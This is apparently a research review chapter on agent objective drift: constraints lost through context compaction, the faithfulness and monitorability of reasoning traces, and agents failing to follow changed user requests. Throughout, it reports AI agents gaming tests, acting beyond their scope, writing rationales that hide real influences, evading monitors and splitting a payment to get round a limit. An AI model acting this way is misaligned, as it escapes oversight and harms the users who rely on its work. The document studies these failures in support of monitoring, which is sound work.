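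### How compaction removes a constraint

Compaction can make an agent lose part of its objective even without pressure. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory* that each new summary builds on the previous one, so the model usually cannot restore what an earlier summary left out.

Suppose the hosting agent's summary keeps all three providers' prices and the instruction to find the cheapest one, but drops the policy on where data may be stored. Provider C, at $800 a month, now appears to be the right answer. The agent will recommend a provider that the company has ruled out, even if every later step is a valid refinement of the task in the summary.

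The software usually keeps the full history in storage, but summarising it again for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarise 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore continue from the latest summary.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove a limit on what any summary can preserve. They compare compaction to a problem in which Alice knows the whole history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob keep his errors below the same rate.

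For instance, suppose an agent has listed the N software packages that a project uses, out of U possible packages. If the user may later ask about any package, a summary that always gives the right answer needs at least

N × log₂(U/N) bits.

For 500 packages out of a million, the summary needs about 5,500 bits. With less room, some questions will get wrong answers, however well the model writes the summary.

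In practice, summaries can fall far short of that limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it they would only ask whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space.

According to Chen (2026) in *Governance Decay*, a summary can drop a user's constraints because summaries are meant to preserve what the agent needs to continue its work, and an old rule can look irrelevant to the current step. Lack of space doesn't explain the loss, since Chen kept the constraints word for word using about 47 tokens. Agents may also lose their subgoals. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) reports that agents rely on the text of their plan staying in the history, but that plans are among the first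 text to be removed because agents write them early.

### How often constraints disappear

Chen tested this with nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Each run opened with a rule, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that would break the rule. Seven models broke the rules in 0% of runs when they could see the full history and in 30% after the history was compacted once.

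In tests with five of the models, agents never broke a rule that the compaction summary kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it left out. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A user's own constraints will often resemble the company policies, because the model can't have learned them in training.

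Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. The table shows how often the agents then broke company policies, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Testing only the model doing the work could therefore miss the main source of risk. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message. Keeping constraints outside the conversation, as SafeHarness does, provides similar protection.

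*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an even larger difference. Agents never exceeded the limits of their task when the compacted history kept the constraints, but did so in 87% of runs when the constraints were omitted. Both studies suggest that shortening the history is safe as long as the constraints remain in it.

These experiments are better at showing the cause than the frequency. All of Chen's runs ended with a request to break the rule, and the summaries had to be very short. When Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. In *Lost in Compaction*, Wang and colleagues tested more broadly whether constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction, and on average only 17% did. But their tests mostly used open models, and they simulated compaction by cutting off histories at 100,000 tokens.

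In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in conditions closer to normal use, giving them long tasks in OpenCode and letting compaction happen during the work. In one set of tasks, the agent had to recreate an existing program without copying it, using the internet or building its version around the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

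About a third of the rules survived ten compactions. If each compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived, since (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017. Most of the loss therefore seems to happen at the start, which makes the first summary especially worth checking. However, the runs that reached a tenth compaction may have differed from the others, and these figures come from only two programs. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI is the only coding agent in its survey that checks its own summaries for lost information.

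Salle and colleagues also examined real conversations between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the description by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

Output checks can easily miss this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, because they could continue from the files they had saved. But on one set of tasks, which involved reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction was frequent. Saving the full history to a file didn't improve its score, perhaps because an agent has to realise that something is missing before it looks for it.

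A missing rule does no harm if the agent never has occasion to break it. If agents always obey the rules they can still see, as they did in Chen's experiment, the chance of a violation is

P(rule lost) × P(occasion to break it) × P(agent breaks it, given both).

Suppose a summary loses a rule a third of the time, an occasion to break it arises in 10% of runs, and the agent then breaks it 38% of the time. About 1.3% of runs would contain a violation. This is only an illustration, because the 10% is invented and the other figures come from different experiments. Such a rate could matter a great deal if the rule protects a live database, but very little if it concerns the format of a report.

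### Reinterpretation in ordinary work

The agent that started ranking hosting providers by speed as well as price lost its objective in another way. Nobody pressured it to consider speed, it didn't inherit another agent's mistake, and it still had access to its instructions.

No published study appears to measure how often agents lose their objective in real long tasks. Most experiments give the agent a rival goal, a faulty history or a summary that omits the relevant rule. Salle and colleagues used real conversations, but measured what summaries left out, not how agents reinterpreted what remained. Ding and colleagues used real sessions, but studied the agent's manner. Saebo and colleagues' runs without persuasive comments come closest, but they don't clearly show whether the agent's objective changed or it failed to follow instructions.

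Individual cases show that agents can change their objective. One agent in the SpecBench study was supposed to write a compiler but stored the expected outputs instead, and agents in the attack on Hugging Face continued after acknowledging that the attack was outside their task. But these cases attracted attention because their results were striking, and they don't show how many other runs involved a similar change.

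Counting wrong results wouldn't give that number either, since an agent can change its criterion and still recommend the right provider. Researchers could adapt Ding and colleagues' method by copying a run's history at intervals and asking the agent, from each copy, what it is trying to achieve. They would also have to compare the answers with the agent's later choices, since Qwen3-235B could name the right goal and still keep the wrong stocks.

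## Whether written reasoning shows what drives the agent's actions

Reading an agent's reasoning trace helps check the agent only if the trace is related to what the agent does. That relationship can be weak, since one agent in the fund experiment stated the right goal without following it. Sceptics doubt that anyone can rely on the trace, because developers train models mainly to produce good results. That training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning a model writes before acting will describe why it acts.

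Defenders of traces reply that when a model solves a hard problem, the text it writes is part of the calculation, so a reader sees at least some of the real work. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run of calculations through the model's layers. Because one pass can do only a limited amount of calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later passes, much as a person does long division on paper.

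Both arguments may be correct, since a model may need its trace for some tasks and not for others.

### Sound reasons and real reasons

A trace can be faithful or unfaithful, and the reasoning in it may or may not validly refine the objective. The hosting example, in which Provider A is the cheapest compliant choice, illustrates all four combinations.

| | Valid refinement | Not a valid refinement |
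|---|---|---|
| **Faithful trace** | The agent writes that A is the cheapest compliant provider and chooses A for that reason. | The agent writes that it will rank on price and speed together and chooses B because B scores better. |
| **Unfaithful trace** | The agent chooses A because A comes first on the company's list, then writes that A is the cheapest compliant provider. | The agent chooses B because a web page called it the market leader, then writes that B's faster migration justifies the price. |

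A judge can reject both invalid arguments by comparing them with the request. But if the trace is unfaithful, the judge's feedback won't address the real cause of the agent's choice. If the web page actually led the agent to choose B, the agent may respond to "ignore speed" by finding another argument for B.

A justification written after the fact is hard to detect when it is sound. The agent that chose by list order leaves the same output and trace as one that compared the prices, so a check that reads only the output and trace cannot tell the two agents apart.

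This matters less when the judge can verify the argument. If the prices in the agent's notes are accurate and complete, A is the cheapest provider whatever made the agent choose it. But if the user had asked for the "most suitable" provider, the agent could justify A on price or B on speed, and a judge might accept either argument. The agent's hidden preference would decide which one it wrote. The argument also would not reliably predict the agent's next decision, because an agent that picks the first provider listed will do so again even if the order changes.

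### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they test what changes its behavior. In one method, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is A". If the model chooses A much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its written reasoning.

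Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models often left such influences out of their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same problem in reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer.

The scoring has to allow for answers that the model would have given anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, write p₁ for the share of runs that end in the chosen answer when the hint is present and p₀ for the share when it is absent. Among the runs with the hint that end in that answer, π is the share in which the model credits the hint. Then:

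R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(1, π / R)

Suppose the model answers A in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. R is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the hint must have influenced at least three quarters of the A answers given with it. If only 30% of those answers come with reasoning that cites the hint as a cause, the score is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

The score describes a set of runs and can't show whether the hint influenced any particular one. A perfect score also proves little by itself, since a model could get one by saying in every run that every factor influenced it.

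The other main method, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), is to cut the trace short or alter a step, then let the model answer from the new version. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the missing or altered text. For the hosting agent, a researcher could replace "rank on price and speed" with "rank on price alone". If the agent still recommended B, the criterion it wrote down probably wasn't driving its choice, although it might instead have noticed the edit and gone back to its earlier plan.

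These methods detect different faults, and no single test detects them all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that hints expose justifications written after the fact. Edits expose cases where the model needs the extra computation but the words don't reflect it. A third kind of test rewords the trace to check whether its exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss.

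### Useful traces that leave things out

A monitor (a person or program that watches an agent for a particular kind of behaviour) doesn't need a complete account of the agent's reasons. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability by how well a monitor can predict some chosen fact about what an agent does. Bürger and colleagues adopt their definition and their division of these facts, or properties, into three types:

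- **Influence:** why the agent acted, such as whether a hint affected its answer.
- **Process:** which steps it took, such as whether it used a certain theorem.
- **Outcome:** what its output is like, such as whether its code cheats on the tests.

For the hosting agent, the property might be that it ranked the providers on something other than price. The agent's trace could omit why it opened A's price list first and still reveal every change of criterion. The trace would then be incomplete but highly monitorable for this purpose. Conversely, a faithful trace might be too compressed for any monitor to understand.

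Bürger and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Models often failed to mention hints and biases, but Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors reading reasoning traces were highly reliable at catching cheating on coding tasks.

A common measure of monitorability multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor flags by the share of good runs it passes. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and passes 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0.

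### When the model needs its trace

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the mixed results. They argued that the failures came from easy tasks, where the model could work out its answer without written reasoning and then write a justification. They expected a monitor to be able to rely on the written reasoning when the model needed it to reach its answer.

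In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues showed that this is too simple. They distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before:

- **Level 0:** the model may not need the trace at all.
- **Level 1:** the model needs the trace to reach its answer.
- **Level 2:** the model also needs the trace to process the particular factor that the monitor is looking for.
- **Level 3:** the model needs several consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that factor.

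In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. Bürger and colleagues removed one fact at a time and generated at least 1,000 reasoning traces with it and 1,000 without it. To rule out cases in which the model knew the answer in advance and justified it afterwards, they kept only those in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but the model almost never credited either one.

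They then tested whether the two facts had influenced the answer without going through the written reasoning. They took traces written without the fact, found the point where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the trace fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other attribute. So most of the influence had come through the reasoning, even though the model hadn't written that it was using these facts.

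A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so the model wasn't necessarily reasoning badly. But an agent's preference for speed could work the same way. If the agent counts each week of migration as $100 and calculates a score for every provider, it will probably have to write the calculation down. If it only leans towards speed, the preference could affect which documents it opens and which drawbacks it lists without appearing as a criterion.

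Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable at level 3 if the model has to spend enough consecutive passes on the factor. Emmons and colleagues' experiments probably reached that level, and their monitors caught nearly everything. The newer experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the failure rates may differ for the largest models.

### Models trained towards a different goal

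*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports the closest test of whether traces reveal a changed objective. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to earn higher scores, called rewards. A reward is misspecified when it favours something other than what the task requires. Developers can't easily avoid this, because they can't check every requirement of a complex task.

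Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models on three tasks. One model in each pair earned rewards for doing what the prompt asked, and the other for doing something different:

| Task in the prompt | What the misspecified reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two answers that people had rated equally good | Preferring the answer from a Gemini model |
| Write code that passes all the tests | Passing some tests and failing others |

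A monitor received the stated intent, the prompt and the trace, and decided whether the model was pursuing that intent or another one. A judge of reasoning fidelity has to answer nearly the same question. The models trained on the wrong reward followed it in 87% of runs on average, but the monitor flagged only 18% of those runs. On the word-limit task, models wrote mainly about staying within the limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. On the coding task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped on two of the tasks but not on the comparison of answers, where the models being monitored rarely mentioned in their traces which model had written which answer.

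The failure didn't depend on contradicting the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the three models. It rose for the third, which tended to list the many topics it planned to cover.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a separate model compare outputs that had earned different rewards and infer what the reward favoured. They then retrained the original models with this description in some of the prompts, which taught the models to write about the reward in their traces. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but it also flagged properly trained models more often, especially on the task of comparing answers.

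Yan and Hewitt tested open models on short tasks, and the models' new goal came from training. An agent that changes its objective during a run may be easier to catch. Yan and Hewitt note that when something in the prompt causes a model to cheat, the model often mentions it, which gives the monitor a clue. A persuasive comment in a code file is this kind of prompt content. A general preference for finishing quickly, learned over thousands of training tasks, is more like the rewards in their experiment, and the agent may never mention it.

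### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models. OpenAI gave monitors the model's reasoning trace, its actions, or both. Monitors that could read the trace still did much better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and more often almost empty.

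The gap narrowed at equal lengths but remained in two sets of tasks. In one of them, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the model's traces contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Justification after the fact is therefore a problem in a leading commercial model as well as in small research models.

Astra also appears to need its trace less often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how long a maths problem takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of solving it without writing any reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. As models improve, more of an agent's ordinary decisions may fall into level 0, where the trace can be an afterthought.

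Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. In some tests the improvement was real, because Astra more often acknowledged the planted information in its final answer, but in others the difference came from monitor errors. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors when testers told it to.

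The cause of the decline is uncertain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) discusses two proposed explanations. Astra may be more capable and so need fewer written steps, or it may be a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times and so does more of the work without writing it down. Press reports attributed this design to Astra, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it.

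Wang and colleagues compared small looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable, but extra loops reduced monitorability on three of eight tasks under stress tests. The models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't settle what happened with Astra. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

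OpenAI released Astra anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". It adds that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the trace. It also reports that Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is encouraging, but some of the difference could be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

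### Conditions for monitoring and access to traces

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in November 2026, set out five conditions for monitoring to work:

1. The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It is faithful.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. The trace lets the monitor catch more than it would from actions alone.

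The conditions form a chain, so a good monitor can't make up for a missing trace. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each disclosed only part of the recommended information on the first four conditions, though all three fully reported on the fifth. The companies also used different tests, which makes their models hard to compare. To check reasoning fidelity, the fourth condition would also have to cover harmless departures from the objective, because a monitor built to detect sabotage isn't designed to flag the choice of an expensive hosting provider.

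Many users can't meet the first condition, because the model's developer controls who sees the trace. A company that buys an agent may receive the full trace, a summary or nothing. Developers have reasons to withhold traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving full access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies.

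Even professional testers have trouble getting reasoning traces. AISI didn't consistently receive summaries of Astra's reasoning through the interface that customers use, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 recognised that they were being tested. It couldn't include GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's traces.

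A summary is better than nothing, but it adds another restatement between the agent and the judge. "Compared A and B and chose B" could accurately summarize the hosting run and still omit the change of criterion. A company that plans to rely on a judge should find out what text the judge will receive, and treat a missing trace as missing evidence rather than a clean result.

### What plans and actions can still reveal

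Without a reasoning trace, a checker can still read the agent's plan, its tool calls and the documents it opened. The checker can also ask the agent to state its criterion before choosing, then see whether the choice fits. These records are useful even when a trace is available, because an agent can mention a limit and then ignore it. In one set of AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra considered the permitted scope in every trace but still often attacked targets outside it.

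A checker can also apply the logic of the hint test to the decision itself. If price is the only criterion for choosing among compliant providers, changing the migration times shouldn't affect the recommendation. The agent that counts each week of migration as $50 a month still correctly recommends A, which scores 1,300 to B's 1,450. But if the checker reruns the decision with a twelve-week migration for A instead of six, A's score rises to 1,600 and the agent switches to B. The switch shows that the agent used the wrong criterion, even though its original answer was right and it wrote nothing about speed.

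The same test identifies the agent that goes by list order, because a checker can reverse the list and see whether its choice changes. Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers vary, and the test needs copies of the tools so that the reruns don't send real emails or payments. It detects only the influences that somebody thinks to vary. The cost of the reruns may be reasonable for a few important decisions, such as choosing a supplier, but few users could afford them for every step of a long task.

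Actions alone are least informative when an agent does poor work. OpenAI notes that a monitor may be unable to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance without reading the reasoning. Similarly, an agent that misses a cheaper provider may have searched badly or stopped taking price into account, and its tool calls could look the same in either case.

### A test for changed objectives

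Most existing tests check whether a model used a hint or cheated, but an agent that gradually gives more weight to speed may do neither. Yan and Hewitt asked their monitor the right question, but they studied goals that came from training and tasks that needed only one answer.

A better test would use long runs in which researchers know from evidence other than the agent's written reasoning that its objective changed. They could drop a constraint from a compaction summary or put persuasive comments in the code, then confirm the change by varying the facts and rerunning the agent's decisions. They would also need runs without interference, including some in which the agent considered another criterion and rejected it, and some in which it reasonably interpreted a vague request.

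The researchers would give three monitors the agent's recorded objective. The first would also receive the agent's actions, the second its written reasoning, and the third both. The researchers would measure how many changes of objective each monitor detected, how often it flagged sound work, and whether it detected a change before the agent did something irreversible.

If the monitor that saw both traces and actions clearly outperformed the one that saw only actions, traces would be worth reading for this purpose even if they failed hint tests. If agents kept writing about the original objective after they stopped pursuing it, as Yan and Hewitt's models did, the trace could make the monitor worse by giving it a sound argument for the wrong action. Developers would then do better to spend the money checking plans and rerunning important decisions.

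## Which objective counts when the user or the facts change

A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning against an outdated request will flag the agent for following its user's latest instructions and pass it for ignoring them. Suppose that halfway through the run, the hosting agent's user writes that the workload must be live within two weeks. Provider A is cheaper but takes six weeks to set up, so Provider B, which takes one week, is now the right answer. An agent that still recommends A has failed, even though it followed the original wording exactly.

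### How an objective can seem to change

In that example, the user changed the request, and the agent has to follow the new one because the user is entitled to change the objective. Its earlier work was right at the time, but the agent must reconsider any conclusion that depended on the old request.

A clarification also applies to work the agent did before receiving it. Suppose the agent asks what "cheapest" means, and the user says it means the total cost over the first year, including engineers' time. The user wanted this from the start, so a ranking by monthly fee was wrong even before the agent asked, though the mistake may have been understandable.

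New facts often change the answer without changing the objective. If A raises its price above B's, B becomes the cheapest compliant provider, and the agent can recommend it without asking anyone. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on changes like this, such as a clinic moving a booked session or an insurer changing a policy's reimbursement limit after the agent has read the old value. The agent can still complete the task, but it has to use the new value.

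Other facts make the objective impossible or pointless. The company might cancel the workload or rule out every provider on its list. The agent should then report this to the user, perhaps with a suggestion, and leave the decision to them. It may instead switch to an easier goal without telling the user. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is diagnosing a failed software release and must not send users to unreviewed code. The agent's new plan counts the task as finished once "production responds" and leaves out the review.

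Finally, the agent may change its criteria on its own, as the hosting agent did when it began to rank providers on speed. Only this case is drift, because the user hasn't asked for anything new and no fact has made the original request unworkable.

An agent can also exceed its task by treating a question as an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a model continue as the user. In one test, this simulated user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one run, Kimi K3 reasoned that a question "might be inviting a solution" and then edited a file. These counts include some harmless edits. A human reviewer disagreed with the judge model on 3 of 10 sampled runs, and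 in those three the agent had changed only comments or documentation.

### Instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep following instructions that no longer apply. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call this intent drift. It differs from goal drift because the user's objective changes and the agent does not adjust.

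Their benchmark, IntentFlux, represents the user's request as a set of goals G. A simulated user changes the set over the course of a conversation:

- Add g: G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete g: G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace g with g′: G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

The conversations contain two kinds of outdated instruction: values that the user later replaces, such as the programming language for a piece of code, and constraints that the user later withdraws. Zhang, Cao and colleagues included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent that obeys one loses marks. The tasks include programming, mathematics and database queries, and each uses its original grader.

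Eight models each completed 58% to 64% of 125 tasks perfectly when a single message gave the final request, and 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59.2% to 18.4%.

Conversation length explains little of this. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 out of 1 when it received the request in one message. It averaged 0.734 in long conversations where nothing changed and 0.469 in equally long ones where the request changed. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent followed an old instruction. Agents often correctly dropped a deleted goal, and a common error in tool-use tasks was putting the new value in the wrong field.

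Zhang, Cao and colleagues also built StateForge, which keeps a list of the user's current requirements. After each user message, a tracking model updates the list and removes conclusions that depended on a requirement the user has dropped. The agent receives the updated list just before it answers. The table shows how Qwen3.5-122B performed with this and other kinds of help.

| What the agent received | Average score |
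|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and a correct list of current requirements | 0.549 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation, shortened by compaction | 0.392 |
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| The conversation, shortened by a rolling summary | 0.354 |

Shortening the history helped little or not at all, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one without showing which applies. StateForge did better. Replacing its list with a correct one raised the score further, so its own list must have contained errors. Even with the correct list, the agent did much worse than when it had never seen the old instructions.

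It isn't clear that the list itself produced the improvement. In a rerun, a plain recap with the same budget of model calls and tokens scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. Only comparisons within one experiment are safe, because Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.240 on medium-difficulty conversations in the eight-model comparison but 0.367 in the StateForge test.

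Restating the request may sometimes be enough. In simulated tasks such as arranging deliveries, the same model scored 0.697 when the request never changed, 0.594 when it did, and 0.720 when the user repeated the complete final request at the end. However, these scores include credit for partial success, and the agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in each of the three conditions.

### Changes that the user doesn't announce

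IntentFlux's simulated user states every change, but real users may change their minds without saying so. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark for studying this. Its simulated user has a hidden objective and begins with a request that misrepresents it, for example by omitting a requirement or relying on a false assumption. The agent must buy products from an online shop or handle customer service for a retailer or an airline.

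The user has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and each rejected proposal uses more. When too little remains, the agent must act on what it knows. The user may also adopt a new objective partway through, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. They won't describe it fully unless the agent asks.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested three agents, each of which adds a layer to the one before:

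- **Revisable ledger:** the agent lists the requirements it has evidence for, those still unresolved, and those that later evidence has overturned.
- **Verification before commitment:** the agent also checks each proposal against every requirement in the ledger before submitting it.
- **Learned clarification:** the agent also keeps a playbook of the questions that proved useful in earlier tasks.

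The table gives their success scores out of 100, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model.

| Agent | Online shop | Retailer | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks questions freely | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Ledger | 56.3 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Ledger and verification | 56.9 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| Ledger, verification and playbook | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

In customer service, most of the improvement came simply from asking questions. The extra layers added a few points, often no more than the variation between runs. The best existing method in each setting came within about two points of the full agent.

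The layers seem to help most when the objective changes. In the retail tasks with a fixed objective, the agent that asked freely scored 86.9 and the full agent scored 86.4. When the objective could change, the agent that asked freely lost 19 points and the full agent lost 15.

In the retail tasks, 74% of the full agent's failures after a change that altered the right answer would have satisfied the previous objective. A test written from the previous request would have passed those runs. The figure for the online shop was only 8%, so the problem depends heavily on the type of task.

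Some evidence suggests that the underlying problem is common. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from an unnamed commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. The user's message can cause this mismatch before the agent has done anything, so the figure doesn't measure drift.

### The words and the purpose

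A harder disagreement arises when the user has said nothing new, but the wording and apparent purpose of the request point to different actions. Some designs hold the agent to an approved text. In Zhu and Wang's system, this is a root task contract, approved by the user or a trusted service, that lists the results the task requires, the states it forbids, limits on resources and the permitted sequences of actions. Before pursuing a new subgoal, the agent must submit a structured description and evidence that the subgoal refines the contract. Free-form text carries no authority, so the agent can't gain permission by arguing about what the user really wants.

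This makes the check exact. In 48 test cases where the agent's plan had drifted, the system prevented every forbidden state, and it completed all 48 matching cases where the plan was sound. But every case could be expressed in the system's formal vocabulary, and Zhu and Wang did not study how to translate ordinary requests into contracts.

Relying on the literal wording of an instruction can fail because nobody can anticipate every case. Forrester's agent kept to a payment limit by splitting one payment into five. Similarly, if Provider A is $1 a month cheaper than B but plans to close next month, recommending A satisfies the request but doesn't help the user.

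Another argument for favouring purpose is that agents often infer unstated wishes correctly. When the full agent succeeded at online shop tasks with hidden requirements, nearly half the time it had not first uncovered all the requirements. Zhang, Chao and colleagues regard such inferences as a valid skill. An agent that needed explicit approval for every inference would lose much of this benefit and exhaust the user's patience.

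A user's purpose is usually broader than their request. A user who asks an agent to "find the cheapest compliant provider" may want to save money, but cancelling the workload would also do that. The user chose one way of saving money, and an agent that works from the purpose alone can discard that choice. More general purposes allow even more actions, and "help the company succeed" could justify recommending almost any provider. The agent may also have inferred the wrong purpose.

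The best defense of relying on the user's purpose is to let it restrict the agent without giving it new permissions. The agent could then refuse to split the payment, or warn the user that A is about to close, but it couldn't choose B because it believes the user would value speed. In defense of relying on the user's words, the best argument is that the user can amend them if they prove inadequate, which leaves a text that others can check. This works only if somebody notices the problem, which may depend on the agent's understanding of the purpose.

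Both replies support asking the user when there is time. If the user is unavailable and the step is easy to undo, the agent can act on its best interpretation and record it as an assumption. If the step is irreversible, waiting is usually safer, but an agent looking after a failing server may do more damage by waiting than by making a reasonable guess.

### What an objective of record holds

An objective of record has to preserve the original request and show what has happened to it since. For a version of the hosting task in which the user also asked for phone support, it might look like this:

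| Entry | Text | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the cheapest compliant hosting provider | User | In force |
| 2 | Store data only in approved countries | Company policy | In force; the user can't remove it |
| 3 | The provider must offer phone support | User | Withdrawn by entry 5 |
| 4 | "Cheapest" means total cost over the first year | User, answering the agent's question | In force; clarifies entry 1 |
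| 5 | Phone support is no longer necessary | User | In force |
| 6 | Rank providers on price and speed together | Agent | Proposed; not in force |

The record must also state who can change what. The user can withdraw their own request for phone support, but not the company's data policy. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) formally separates permission to submit amendments from permission to delete a protected constraint.

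Each amendment needs a source because agents read many messages from people who have no authority over the task. In *When the Plan Changes* (2026), a notice that changes an objective names its issuer and the goal it affects. It also carries two markers, one showing whether the notice really came from that issuer and the other showing whether the issuer may make the change. A genuine email from a colleague could pass the first check and fail the second. The experiments varied the two markers together, so they don't show whether agents can tell a genuine notice from an authorized one. When one agent passes a notice to another, the original stays attached, which prevents a colleague's suggestion from turning into an instruction.

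Permissions can lapse while the wording of the task stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes 36 runs in which an agent's authority changed during the task. When a GPT model had a tool for looking up its current status, it checked after the change in 34 of the runs, and the number of runs it completed without authority fell from 25 to 2. An agent therefore needs access to the current record, not only the copy it received at the start.

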